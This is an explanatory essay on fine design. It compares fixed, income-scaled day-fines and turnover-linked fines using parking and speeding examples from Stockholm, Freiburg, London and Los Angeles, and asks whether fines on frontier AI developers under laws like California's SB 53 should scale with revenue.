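# Should fines on frontier AI developers scale with revenue? Lessons from day-fines and Stockholm parking tickets

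## What are fixed, income-scaled and turnover-linked fines meant to do?

Whoever writes a rule punishable by a fine has to decide how large the fine should be and whether it should depend on who is paying. Most parking tickets are the same for everyone. Criminal courts in Sweden, Finland and a number of other countries adjust many fines to the offender's income. Company law has a rough counterpart, in which the maximum fine rises with the firm's annual revenue, and the European Union's AI Act applies that design to companies that build artificial intelligence. The two practices seem to address a similar problem, since a fixed fine may matter little to a millionaire or a very large company. Whether this similarity supports scaling AI developers' fines with revenue depends partly on what a fine is for, and fines have several purposes.

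### Same offence, different offenders

A fixed fine is the same amount for everyone who commits the same offence. If two drivers are each fined €100 for parking illegally, the one who takes home €2,000 a month loses a twentieth of a month's income, and the one who takes home €20,000 loses a two-hundredth. Stockholm's parking charge is fixed in this way, and wardens issued 5,462 tickets in twelve months on a single street there, according to Karlgren (2026), in *Stockholm*.

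To set a day-fine, the court chooses a number of days based on the gravity of the offence and multiplies it by a daily amount that depends on the offender's income. Sweden's parking charge lies outside the day-fine system, but suppose illegal parking earned two days and the daily amounts were €40 for the low earner and €400 for the high earner. The low earner would owe €80 and the high earner €800.

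Suppose a safety rule requires two AI companies, one with annual revenue of $20 million and the other with $20 billion, to tell the regulator about serious accidents involving their models, and each fails to report one. A fixed fine of $1 million would be 5 per cent of the small company's annual revenue, while the large company takes in that much in under half an hour. A turnover-linked fine is a company fine whose maximum or starting amount is a percentage of annual turnover, another word for revenue (the money that comes in before costs). With a ceiling of 3 per cent, the regulator could fine the small company up to $600,000 and the large one up to $600 million.

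A fine of "up to" a percentage of turnover differs from a day-fine because the percentage sets only the legal maximum, while a day-fine calculation sets the amount the offender actually owes. The regulator may impose far less than the maximum, so in principle both companies could pay $500,000. The resemblance to a day-fine is closer where the percentage sets the starting amount and the regulator adjusts it up or down.

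### What a fine can be for

Deterrence means preventing violations by making people or firms expect to lose from them. In an Amsterdam Law School (2023) article, the law-and-economics scholar Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci uses speeding to make the deterrence case for day-fines. A fixed ticket may not bother wealthy drivers much, so some of them choose to drive fast. Cars then travel at very different speeds on the same road, which raises everyone's risk of an accident, including for people who could never afford to speed. On this view, how heavily a fine weighs on the person who pays it matters only because it affects how people drive.

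Equal burden is a different aim. On this view, two people who commit the same offence should be punished about equally, and a €100 fine is much harsher for the poorer of the two drivers. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in the eighteenth century, held that "Pecuniary punishments should always be regulated by the fortune of the offender". A day-fine could achieve this even if it changed nobody's parking habits, whereas a fixed fine high enough to deter nearly everyone would still fall unequally on the few who still broke the rule.

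The Bentham line comes from a footnote in Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968 and revived the economic study of law enforcement. Becker quotes the line to disagree with it. He argues that if the goal is to minimise society's losses from offences, the fine should equal the harm done plus the cost of catching and convicting the offender, and should not depend directly on the offender's income. The fine is then a form of compensation, and a car that blocks a bus delays the passengers by the same number of minutes whether its owner is rich or poor.

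Compensation in Becker's sense goes to the public at large, who are not always the people harmed. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of the subject, explain when victims can enforce the law themselves and when the state has to. Victims who know who harmed them can sue for damages, which gives them a reason to bring what they know to court. The state has to investigate and prosecute when victims do not know who caused the harm or when the culprit is hard to find, as with many violations of environmental and safety rules.

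Finally, fines raise public revenue. A city may come to rely on income from parking fines, which is in tension with deterrence because a fine that stopped every violation would raise nothing. Raising revenue also overlaps with redistribution. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Against Day Fines* grants that income-based fines can work as a form of progressive taxation, but argues that more direct progressive taxes would leave people better off.

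Becker thought that criminal justice in the United States pursued a mixture of deterrence, compensation and vengeance, and that no system could generally achieve all of them at once. The parking case shows why. Suppose the blocked bus's passengers lose €20 worth of time. Compensation would require €20 from either driver. Equal burden would require one driver to pay ten times as much as the other, but the court couldn't work out either amount from the delay to the bus. A city that wants revenue would prefer a fine that keeps enough people parking badly. Whether a fine works therefore depends on what it is meant to do.

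### When a violation pays

Economists usually put the deterrence aim as a comparison. A violation pays when

g > p × F

where g is the gain from breaking the rule, p the probability of having to pay the fine, and F the size of the fine. The product p × F is the expected penalty. The condition assumes an offender who cares only about the average result and is indifferent to risk.

Suppose parking illegally saves twelve minutes. The low earner values an hour at €15 and the high earner at €150, so the low earner gains €3 and the high earner gains €30. Wardens catch one in ten illegally parked cars.

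| | Low earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from parking illegally | €3 | €30 |
| Expected penalty, fixed fine of €100 | €10 | €10 |
| Expected penalty, day-fine of €80 or €800 | €8 | €80 |
| Expected penalty, fixed fine of €100, four cars in ten caught | €40 | €40 |

Under the fixed fine, the low earner loses €7 on average by parking there, while the high earner gains €20. Both lose under the day-fine, but they also lose in the last row, where the fine stays at €100 for everyone and the city sends more wardens.

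Both drivers face the same expected penalty under a fixed fine, so they differ only in what they gain from the offence. The high earner puts a higher money value on twelve minutes, partly because each euro matters less to someone who has many. A €100 fine would still deter a rich offender whose gain was small.

In this simple version, only the product of the fine and the chance of being caught matters, so a €1,000 fine with one car in a hundred caught has the same expected penalty as a €100 fine with one in ten caught. Large, rare fines save money on wardens, and Becker's essay is usually cited for the conclusion that the state should therefore set fines as high as it can and spend less on detection. But Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does.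 Polinsky and Shavell point out that when people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum, because even a small chance of a ruinous bill makes them worse off.

The condition also explains why a fine that would compensate for the harm in a single case can fail to deter. A fine equal to the €20 of harm has an expected value of €2 when wardens catch one car in ten, and neither driver would move their car for that. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is to divide the harm by the probability of detection, which gives €20 ÷ 0.1 = €200 and makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. If imposing each fine costs the authority another €15, they add that to the fine, bringing it to €215.

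At €200 the low earner stays away. The high earner still parks, because a gain of €30 exceeds an expected penalty of €20. In this framework that is the right result, since the driver gains more than the passengers lose, but many people would call it a failure. "Deterrence" can mean stopping only the violations that do more harm than good, or stopping all violations. Stopping all of them requires an expected penalty above the largest gain any offender might make, whatever the harm. People who see a safety rule as a prohibition probably want to stop all violations, while those who see it as a way to make companies bear the cost of the risks they create want to stop only those that do more harm than good.

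### What AI laws ask of frontier developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law draws the line differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law, from September 2025, as the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Under the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All such developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, to a state office within 15 days. Developers whose revenue, together with that of affiliated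 companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety plan and assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

A company can break most of these duties, for example by publishing no safety plan or ignoring the one it published, without anyone getting hurt. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, from penalties for the harm that results if the tank ruptures. A penalty for the act can be much smaller and deter equally well, because it only has to match the expected harm. If ignoring a safety plan added a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 billion accident, the expected harm would be $10 million, which far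 more companies could pay. But someone has to estimate that probability, and for a new kind of AI model the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The gain from breaking a rule is also different for a company. A developer that skips a risk assessment might save a few weeks of staff time, which is worth little, or it might release a model ahead of a competitor, which could be worth a great deal. One that stays silent about an incident avoids bad publicity and perhaps an investigation. Some of these gains probably grow with the size of the business, but none is simply a percentage of revenue.

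### The argument in four steps

The case for revenue-linked AI fines that borrows from day-fines can be put as follows.

1. Fixed fines fail to deter the rich.
2. Scaling fines to income fixes this.
3. Companies resemble rich individuals in the relevant way.
4. So fines on AI developers should follow revenue.

Step 1 is a claim about behaviour. It holds if wealthy people break a rule more often than they would if the fine burdened them as much as it burdens others. Showing that they can afford the fine is not enough, since many people can afford parking tickets and still avoid getting them.

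Step 2 is also about behaviour rather than fairness. If income-scaled fines spread the burden of punishment more evenly without changing the number of offences, they would meet the equal-burden aim, but step 2 would still be false.

Step 3 extends the argument from people to firms. The "relevant way" is how they respond to money. A company with billions in revenue supposedly disregards a small fine for the same reason that a high earner disregards a parking ticket. The step also assumes that revenue measures how much a given fine will matter to a company, as income does for a person.

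Step 4 is a recommendation, and it could be right even if the argument for it is wrong. Someone might reject the comparison with rich drivers and still want AI fines to scale with revenue, arguing that larger developers gain more from a violation or put more people at risk. That argument would need evidence about AI companies, which can't come from parking tickets or day-fines.

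## What do the Stockholm parking figures show about wealthy drivers?

In November 2026 Stockholm's traffic office listed the inner-city streets where wardens had written the most parking tickets over twelve months. Valhallavägen had 5,462, about 15 a day and nearly 2,000 more than any other street. It lies in Östermalm, the most ticketed of the inner city's four administrative areas. Östermalm's ten most ticketed streets had 29,101 tickets in total, according to Karlgren, who reported the list in the business newspaper Dagens PS. He also quotes an email about the causes from the traffic office to the daily Svenska Dagbladet.

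The Stockholm traffic office counted parking tickets by street, so its figures don't show who owned the cars or how much the owners earned. The figures therefore can't establish that fixed fines fail to deter the wealthy, even though Östermalm gets the most tickets and is a rich district, with the highest housing prices in Sweden according to Nordstjernan's *Watch where you park in Stockholm*.

### A flat charge, sent to the car's owner

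Illegal parking on a Swedish public street leads to a *felparkeringsavgift*, or parking charge. On private land, the landowner or a parking company issues a separate "control fee" under a different law, according to *Fees for wrongful parking*, the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' guide for diplomats. The government requires the public charge to be at least 75 kronor and at most 1,300 (roughly €120), and each municipality sets its own amounts within that range, according to the tariff of Alingsås kommun (2023), a municipality in western Sweden.

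In Huddinge, just south of Stockholm, for example, the amount of a parking ticket depends only on the type of offence. Huddinge kommun's *Taxa för felparkeringsavgifter* (2021) sets it at 500 kronor for leaving a car in a paid space without paying, 900 for double parking, blocking a driveway or stopping in a space reserved for buses, and 1,300 for the top category.

The bill goes to whoever was the car's registered owner at the time. According to the Swedish Transport Agency's *Parking tickets*, the owner has eight days to pay, then gets a reminder with another 21 days, then a second reminder with a 150-kronor surcharge and 21 days more. After that, the agency passes the case to the Swedish Enforcement Authority for collection. An owner who thinks the ticket is wrong can contest it with the police and then in a district court.

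Today's parking charge falls on the car's registered owner, so nobody has to identify the driver. According to a parliamentary committee report, Tredje lagutskottet's *Utlåtande i anledning av Kungl. Maj:ts proposition med förslag till kungörelse* (1969), the government proposed owner liability that year because the authorities increasingly had to drop parking cases when nobody could prove who had been driving. Owner liability is one reason it would be awkward to turn the charge into a day-fine, since a court would have to know whose income to use. The registered owner might be the driver, but might also be the driver's mother, employer or car rental company.

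Stockholm has been unhappy with the size of its parking fines for some time. In an undated paper on Insyn Sverige, a site that publishes municipal documents, the city argued that higher parking fees also required higher penalties for illegal parking. It wanted to lobby the government, which had not raised the amounts in the parking ordinance since 2004. The city also noted that passengers caught without a ticket on Stockholm's public transport had to pay 1,200 kronor.

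That ordinance may now change. On 18 November 2026 the government requested comments on a letter about it from Sveriges Kommuner och Regioner (SKR), the association of Swedish municipalities and regions. The title of the notice, Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av skrivelse från Sveriges Kommuner och Regioner om förändring av förordning* (2026), does not specify the change. It could be a higher maximum, since the ordinance contains the limits, but it could also be something else. The tax authority has decided that some parking charges are subject to value-added tax, according to Transportstyrelsen's *Konsekvensutredning av ändrade föreskrifter om parkeringsanmärkningar och felparkeringsavgift*, and the Transport Agency has already proposed new rules on what a ticket must contain as a result. (VAT is a tax on sales, so for tax purposes these charges seem to have become more like a price.) In December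 2025 SKR also asked for the Transport Agency to take over contested tickets, a change unrelated to the amounts (SKR 2025).

### Why Östermalm could top the list with ordinary drivers

The number of tickets on a street depends on how many cars park there, how often their drivers break a rule and how often a warden comes past. Only the rate of rule-breaking is related to drivers' attitudes to fines, and it also depends on how confusing the signs are.

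The number of cars can change quickly without any change in drivers' incomes. Karlgren reports that after the price of public transport in Stockholm halved in 2026, the parking company Europark recorded 12 per cent fewer parkings in September in the city's tariff 1 area. The published ticket totals are also per street, so a long street with hundreds of spaces will have a higher total than a short one.

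Many of the cars probably belong to visitors. Nordstjernan's article, which advises tourists to avoid driving in Östermalm, mentions its many restaurants and nightclubs. Someone who drives in from a suburb for dinner and overstays adds one to Östermalm's total, whatever they earn. (The same article gives 4,512 tickets a year for the whole of Östermalm. Valhallavägen alone now exceeds that, so the two counts are almost certainly not measuring the same thing.)

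The reasons for parking tickets are weak evidence of who receives them. According to the traffic office, the most common reason by far is not paying for the space, and the second is parking on a street's cleaning day or night. Residents can buy parking for a month at a time, at 1,600 kronor for 30 days in one of the zones listed in the City of Stockholm's *Tariff zones and fees*. A resident who has done so can't forget to start the parking app, so tickets for non-payment probably fall more heavily on visitors. Street-cleaning tickets go to cars that stay put, which are more likely to belong to people who live nearby. A breakdown of Östermalm's tickets by cause would therefore provide a little information about the mix of residents and visitors, but nothing direct about income.

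Some drivers get tickets for breaking the rules by accident. The Swedish Police Authority's *Your responsibility as driver and frequent questions and answers* warns that the police cannot make exceptions for human error, such as entering the wrong registration number in the app or missing a sign. A driver who paid for the wrong car still owes the charge. Charges can do little to prevent such mistakes beyond making people check more carefully.

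The number of parking violations recorded depends a great deal on patrols. Gössling, Humpe and colleagues (2021), in *Parking violations as an economic gamble for public space*, obtained data on all 181,735 violations that wardens recorded in 2019 in Freiburg, a German city of 230,000 people. The wardens went on 12,397 patrols and recorded an average of about 15 violations on each. The number of recorded violations rose closely with the number of patrols (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that they always rose together). The researchers estimate that 60 per cent more patrols in the inner city would raise recorded violations by 36 per cent.

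This estimate comes from existing variation in patrols rather than from an experiment. Drivers who noticed the extra wardens might start paying, which would shrink the increase. Still, the estimate suggests that if Stockholm sent 60 per cent more wardens to Östermalm than to another area with the same cars and drivers, Östermalm could easily end up with a third more tickets.

### The same reasoning in Los Angeles

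Inferring what individuals do from the averages of the places where they do it is known as the ecological fallacy. It could mislead badly here, since Los Angeles shows the opposite pattern to Stockholm. *The Unequal Spatial Distribution of City Government Fines* compares Los Angeles's 2016 parking tickets across neighbourhoods and finds more tickets where more renters, young adults and Black residents lived.

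The concentration of parking tickets in Östermalm doesn't show that the rich disregard fines, just as the concentration in Los Angeles neighbourhoods with many renters and young people doesn't show that those groups do. Renters may have fewer garages and so park more on the street, or the city may send more wardens to their neighbourhoods. Community advocates in Los Angeles hold that ticketing is concentrated on economically vulnerable areas, and ticket locations are at least the right measure for that complaint.

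Unlike the Stockholm list, the Los Angeles study also separates the rules that visitors tend to break from the rest. Hispanic neighbourhoods with a Hispanic council member had higher ticket rates for time-limit and permit violations, and for evening and overnight violations, which are more likely to involve outsiders' cars. A council member might well prefer wardens to ticket people who vote elsewhere, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone arranged it.

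Tickets can also cluster within a neighbourhood. A single corner in Los Angeles's Koreatown generated more than $760,000 in fines in roughly the first half of 2026, according to LAist's *6 things to know about the worst places to park in LA* (2026). Something about the spaces, the rules or the enforcement there is a likelier explanation than drivers who are unusually indifferent to money.

### What data would settle it

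The obvious improvement would be to match each ticket to the income of the car's owner. In Sweden this could start from existing records, because the Transport Agency has to identify the registered owner of every ticketed car to send the reminders, and the tax authorities know what people earn.

Tickets for each income group would have to be counted per car and per hour parked, because a group that parks more can get more tickets in total but fewer per hour. Suppose that on one street, high-income owners get 1,000 tickets over 200,000 hours of parking, and low-income owners get 800 over 100,000 hours. The high-income owners got 5 tickets per 1,000 hours and the low-income owners got 8. The counts would also have to come from the same streets at the same times, so that both groups faced the same wardens and signs.

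Parking apps could supply the parking hours of drivers who pay. The hours of drivers who don't pay matter more but are harder to get, so researchers would probably have to survey parked cars independently of the wardens. Company cars are also a problem, because a senior manager's car may belong to the employer or a leasing firm. A study that dropped such cars could lose many of the high earners it was meant to examine.

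Even clear evidence that high earners get more tickets per hour would not show why. They might care less about 900 kronor, or they might be in more of a hurry. A change in the charge would be a better test. If a municipality raised its charge from 900 to 1,300 kronor and low-income owners cut their violations much more than high-income owners did, this would suggest that a fixed charge deters the rich less. Swedish municipalities set their own tariffs, so a researcher could compare places that raised the charge with places that did not.

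### Two claims from a Salt Lake City column

In *Death to Violators!* (2016), a City Weekly column, Salt Lake City estate agent Babs De Lay writes that Stockholm University's psychology department found that people who park illegally in disabled spaces usually own expensive cars. She adds that Stockholm's traffic office considers fines low enough for richer people to ignore.

If true, both would be more relevant than the list of streets, but De Lay names no study, researcher, official or year for either. The rest of her column is a light piece on parking around the world, in which she jokingly credits Wikipedia for an anecdote about the ancient Assyrians. The claim about disabled spaces is hearsay and should carry no weight until someone produces the study. The word "usually" also means little unless we know how many of the cars parked nearby were expensive. Expensive cars might be the usual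 offenders in Östermalm simply because most cars there are expensive.

The claim about the traffic office is a bit more plausible, because Stockholm did think its charges were too low. In 2008 officials proposed raising the charge for the most serious violations from 700 to 900 kronor, according to Insyn Sverige's *Höjning av parkeringavgifter och felparkeringsavgifter* (2008). Those violations included misusing a disabled space and stopping in a bus lane or on a pedestrian crossing. But the city's stated reason, in its undated paper, was that the charge had fallen behind parking fees and the penalty for fare-dodging. A charge can be too low in that sense for everybody, and a higher flat charge would fix that. So the traffic office may have said what De Lay attributes to it, but there is no good reason to rely on that claim.

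### When not paying is the better bet for everyone

Gössling and colleagues also worked out when drivers in Freiburg would save money by not paying for parking. They divided the city into hexagons 250 metres across and estimated the risk of a ticket in each one for each hour of the day. For example, if wardens recorded at least one violation in a hexagon between 10 and 11 o'clock on two days out of ten, the estimated risk there at that hour was 20 per cent.

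An hour's parking in the inner city cost €3.20, and the fine for not paying was €10. With a 20 per cent risk of being fined, the expected penalty was €2, so a driver who didn't pay saved an average of €1.20. The break-even risk was 32 per cent. Germany doubled the fine to €20 in July 2021, which halved the break-even risk to 16 per cent.

| | Inner city | Surrounding zone |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fee per hour | €3.20 | €2.60 |
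| Share of hexagon-hours when not paying is cheaper, €10 fine | 86.1% | 99.9% |
| The same share with a €20 fine | 61.3% | 94.4% |
| Fine needed to make paying cheaper half the time | €25.43 | €98.15 |

This calculation does not depend on income. A cleaner and a banker save the same €3.20 fee and face the same wardens, so for most of the day not paying had a lower expected cost for both. Violations can therefore be widespread in a city even if no rich drivers are disregarding the fines. The last row also shows how much an adequate fine depends on enforcement. Wardens visited the surrounding zone less often, so the fine there would have to be almost four times as high as in the inner city, even though parking was cheaper.

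The percentages describe what would make financial sense, and drivers may behave differently. Many people pay for parking out of habit or because they think they should, without estimating the odds. The wardens did see some drivers calculating, however. One said that after Freiburg raised its parking fees, "now people poker for real", and officials knew of repeat offenders who got as many as 50 fines in a year. It is unknown whether these people were rich, because the city supplied anonymised data on violations.

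The method probably overstates the risk by treating it as constant for the whole hour, when it drops to zero once the warden has walked past. It may also understate the risk, because a patrol that found no violations would be missing from the data. The researchers think such patrols were rare, since wardens told them that every patrol found some violations.

### Tickets that nobody collects

London's foreign supercars are perhaps the most vivid case of rich drivers ignoring parking fines. Each summer wealthy visitors bring Ferraris and Lamborghinis from the Gulf to the expensive parts of the city, and some leave them in bus stops and loading zones. Some owners spend about $34,000 each way to fly the car in, while a ticket costs $150 to $215. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the car news site Carscoops, the central London borough of Westminster tried between 2018 and 2022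 to collect on 13,423 tickets issued to cars registered in the United Arab Emirates, and owners paid 1 per cent of them.

At that rate, a $200 ticket has an expected cost of $2, even for a driver who gets one every time. British authorities often can't get the owner's address for a car registered outside Europe, and the government has said it has no plans to give councils broader powers to seize cars over unpaid parking penalties. These drivers may well be too rich to care about $200, but they would also have little reason to care about $2,000 if they could leave without paying it. To tell whether wealth or the ease of not paying explains their behavior, one would have to compare them with equally rich people whose cars are registered in Britain, whom Westminster can find.

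The Local reported that foreign embassy staff in Sweden had also run up more than 600 unpaid tickets worth 400,000 kronor. They did not have to pay because they had diplomatic immunity.

The same article describes Sweden's largest parking debtors, from a list that the news agency Siren compiled from the Enforcement Authority's records. One driver in Malmö owed about 30 million kronor. This person had been the registered owner of more than 2,000 cars, according to UPI (2013), and had not held a valid driving licence for over three years. Presumably other people were using the cars, and the registered owner had lent a name so that the tickets would go to someone who would never pay.

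Holding the registered owner liable had dealt with unidentified drivers, but it also let drivers avoid charges by registering their cars to people with no assets. Such owners are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the full harm they cause, so a larger fine has no added effect on them. Scaling the charge to the registered owner's income would have made matters worse, because drivers could have chosen the poorest available owner and received the lowest charges as well.

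Sweden responded with an amendment that bans the use of a vehicle once its unpaid parking charges exceed 5,000 kronor and six months have passed since that debt fell due (*Lag om ändring i lagen (1976:206) om felparkeringsavgift*, published in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling, 2020). Four unpaid tickets at the maximum rate exceed that amount. The authorities can also take the number plates, under rules that the government detailed in Regeringskansliet's *Användningsförbud och avskyltning av fordon med obetalda felparkeringsavgifter*.

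There is some evidence from New York that this kind of measure works. Gössling and colleagues cite research by the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel on diplomats there, who left 150,000 parking fines unpaid between 1997 and 2002. Their violations rose by more than 8 per cent for each month they lived in the city, as they learned that nothing happened to people who didn't pay. Violations fell only when the city began removing the licence plates from repeat offenders' cars.

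## Should a richer offender pay more for the same offence?

Suppose better data showed that Östermalm's high earners break parking rules more often because the charge is trivial to them. The city could charge them more, or it could leave the charge alone on the grounds that breaking the rules is acceptable if offenders pay for the trouble they cause. The second response is close to the standard starting point in the economics of fines.

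### Why wealth drops out of the basic formula

For offenders who are indifferent to risk, the best fine in Becker's framework is the one from the parking example, the harm, H, divided by the probability of detection:

F = H / p

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula to Bentham, who also wanted fines to depend on the offender's fortune. The formula doesn't include fortune, so a rich offender owes more only for doing more harm or for being harder to catch.

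The two drivers from earlier take home €2,000 and €20,000 a month and value an hour at €15 and €150. Speeding on one road saves ten minutes, which is worth €2.50 to the low earner and €25 to the high earner. Each speeding trip also imposes €8 of accident risk on other people, and cameras catch one such trip in fifty, so the formula gives a fine of €8 ÷ 0.02 = €400.

The low earner keeps to the limit because the time saved is worth €2.50, less than the expected penalty of €8. The high earner speeds. Over fifty trips, this driver gains €1,250 worth of time, causes €400 of harm and pays one €400 fine. A €4,000 fine would deter this driver and spare other people €400 of harm, but the driver would lose €1,250 worth of time. On this accounting, society would be €850 worse off, so the high earner is supposed to speed and pay the fine.

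The Overcoming Bias post against day-fines makes the same point with a trade between two drivers who value their time at $9 and $18 an hour. The $18 driver takes two seconds less care and gains a cent, the $9 driver takes two seconds more and loses half a cent, and the $18 driver pays the $9 driver three-quarters of a cent. Both end up better off, and the accident rate stays the same. But real speeding fines go to the state, so the more careful driver isn't paid. The example therefore shows that both drivers could be better off, but not that a fixed fine makes them so.

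### Whose ten minutes are worth more?

The €850 depends on valuing the high earner's ten minutes at ten times the low earner's. Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count*, states the convention used here, that a benefit is worth the most a person would pay for it. Rich people will pay more for nearly everything, perhaps because their time produces more, as when a surgeon is late for an operation, or perhaps only because they have so much money that they would hardly miss €25.

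If the second reason is the whole explanation, it seems odd to treat the high earner's minutes as more valuable to society. If everyone's ten minutes are valued at €2.50, fifty speeding trips produce €125 of benefit and €400 of harm, whoever is driving. Both drivers should then keep to the limit, but a €400 fine is too small to make the high earner do so.

Dari-Mattiacci, Immordino and Russo (2025), in *Fines for unequal societies*, build a model on this basis. The gain from the offence is something other than money and is the same for rich and poor, while each extra euro is worth less to people who have more of them. If v(w) is the value a person gets from wealth w, a fine F that is certain to follow the offence deters them as long as

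v(w) − v(w − F) > g

where g is now measured in wellbeing. The left side is how much the fine hurts. To hurt the rich as much as the poor, it has to be a larger sum.

How much larger a richer offender's fine should be depends on how quickly money loses its value as wealth grows. Suppose wellbeing follows the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Then a €100 fine for someone with €2,000 hurts as much as a €1,000 fine for someone with €20,000, and the right fine is a fixed share of what the offender has, much like a day-fine. If wellbeing instead follows the square root of wealth, money loses its value more slowly, and the matching fine for the richer person is only about €319. The diminishing value of money therefore supports charging the rich more, but in strict proportion to wealth only if the logarithmic relationship is roughly right. *Income-Based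 Fines*, by Payne and Kaila, likewise concludes that Finland's speeding fines should depend somewhat on income, though less steeply than they do. The argument also assumes that money loses value to the offender as wealth grows, which is plausible for a person but much less obvious for a company.

In the model, when an authority must charge everyone the same fine, the best fine is too low for the rich and too high for the poor. It is further from the right level for the rich. There are fewer rich people, and a slightly higher fine changes their behaviour less, so the authority sets the fine mostly with the poor in mind.

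None of this applies to offences committed for money. Friedman points out that stealing $100 yields the same $100 to a rich thief as to a poor one, so the same fine should deter both. If anything, the rich thief needs less deterring, because his time is worth more. But a richer person would pay more for the opportunity to speed or to hit someone in anger, so deterring him takes a higher fine. Even then, Friedman adds, a higher fine for the rich is efficient only if deterring them is worth the cost of enforcement.

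### Dislike of risk

The basic formula assumes that a one-in-fifty chance of losing €400 bothers people as much as losing €8 for certain. Most people dislike the gamble more, as the same curve implies. If each euro is worth more when you have fewer left, the last euros of a large fine hurt the most.

If we use the logarithmic curve and assume that a month's pay is all the money each driver has, the low earner would pay €8.91 to avoid the risk and the high earner €8.08, so they barely differ. Now suppose the authority saves on cameras by catching one trip in two hundred and charging €1,600. The expected penalty is still €8, but the low earner would now pay about €16 to avoid the risk, and the high earner only €8.34.

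Rare, heavy fines therefore burden the poor much more than their expected value suggests. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) expect the gap between the best fine for the rich and the best fine for the poor to widen, but only if people mind risk less as they get richer. For an ordinary traffic fine, which is small compared with most people's wealth, the effect is probably too slight to justify checking anyone's income.

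### When the poor cannot pay

The main result of the 1984 paper is that the rich should pay more for the same offence because the poor can't pay enough. This result holds without risk aversion or the diminishing value of money. Offenders in the paper's model care only about average outcomes, and their gains from offending do not depend on wealth.

Suppose two people each have a van-load of old paint that costs €600 to dispose of legally. Dumping it in a wood does €1,000 of harm, and the authorities catch one dumper in twenty. The formula gives a fine of €20,000. One person owns €200,000 and the other owns €5,000. Even if the state takes everything the poorer person has, the expected penalty is €250, so that person dumps the paint. If the richer person also faced a fine of €5,000, they would dump it too. With a fine of €20,000, their expected penalty is €1,000, so they pay for legal disposal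 instead.

The authority could deter the poorer person too by catching more dumpers, but in the model detection is expensive and fines cost nothing to collect. The authority therefore starts by raising the fine and cutting detection to match, until the fine equals everything the poor own. It should then cut detection a little further, because the first extra offences this allows bring offenders almost as much gain as they cause harm, so society loses less from them than it saves on detection. This leaves the poor somewhat underdeterred. The rich face the same odds of being caught, but a higher fine can correct their underdeterrence at no cost.

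This is a limited case for scaling, because the fine rises with wealth only until it reaches H/p. Someone with €2 million would owe €20,000 for the paint, the same as someone with €200,000, whereas an income-based fine would keep rising. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) finds that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most. The dumping case shows why, since taking all €200,000 from the richer person would mean an expected penalty of €10,000, ten times the harm.

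The model also takes everything poor people own for one load of paint, whereas day-fines are supposed to be easier on them. Collecting fines from people with little money also costs money and is unreliable. Chicago raised its fine for driving without a city sticker from $120 to $200 in 2012, and by 2018 drivers owed more than $275 million in unpaid sticker fines, according to Chicago Booth's *Lower Fines Could Lead to Higher Revenues*. In that article, marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé argues that if someone can find $50 but not $200, a $50 fine still deters them and the city actually gets the money. The 1984 model leaves out this reason to charge the poor less, though Dubé had not yet tested the idea on fines when he wrote the article.

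### Two drivers under three fines

In the driving example, the authority could keep the €400 fine, raise it to €1,300 for everybody, or charge each driver a fifth of their monthly income.

| | Fixed fine of €400 | Fixed fine of €1,300 | A fifth of a month's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, low earner (gains €2.50) | €8 | €26 | €8 |
| Expected penalty, high earner (gains €25) | €8 | €26 | €80 |
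| Who speeds? | High earner | Nobody | Nobody |
| Share of a month's income, low earner | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| Share of a month's income, high earner | 2% | 6.5% | 20% |

The high earner stops speeding under either of the last two fines, so a large enough fixed fine can deter the rich without scaling. The income-scaled fine does this without taking two-thirds of a month's pay from a low earner who would never speed on purpose but might one day miss a sign.

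### Equal punishment as equal burden

The equal-burden aim applies even to drivers whom no fine could have deterred. If two drivers misread a sign on an unfamiliar road and each gets a €400 ticket, the fine might take a fifth of one driver's monthly income and a fiftieth of the other's. People who find this unfair object to the unequal burden, so evidence that fixed fines deter the rich would not answer them.

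Alec Schierenbeck argues in the University of Chicago Law Review that richer offenders should pay more because the justice system should treat like offenders alike. He thinks a $250 speeding ticket fails to do this, because it is about a week's pay at the American minimum wage but means little to a millionaire.

Becker accepts that if punishments should have the same money value for everyone, richer people should serve shorter prison sentences, because their time is worth more. If a month in prison costs our two drivers €2,000 and €20,000 in lost pay, a €20,000 punishment is ten months for the first and one month for the second. Friedman describes an article by the economist John Lott that goes further and treats the lower conviction rates of rich defendants as evidence that American justice is efficient.

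Most people would be appalled by shorter prison sentences for the rich, including, I suspect, many who support fixed fines. They think a rich person should serve as many months as anyone else for the same offence. A day-fine applies that idea to money by setting the punishment in days and then working out what a day is worth for each offender. Someone who rejects shorter sentences for the rich therefore has at least some reason to accept larger fines for them.

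Fines that take the same share of income may still impose unequal burdens. Dubé reports research by Steven Mello, who linked Florida traffic tickets to drivers' credit reports and payroll records. For the poorest quarter of drivers, a $175 ticket caused about as much financial distress as a significant drop in earnings. A fine of a fifth of a month's pay can make someone without savings miss the rent, while a high earner just saves less that month. Strictly equal burdens might require the percentage itself to rise with income.

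### Replies to the equal-burden argument

One reply is that equally wrong acts deserve equal fines, and both drivers put the same pedestrians at the same risk. Becker thinks income should not directly affect a fine, just as race and sex should not.

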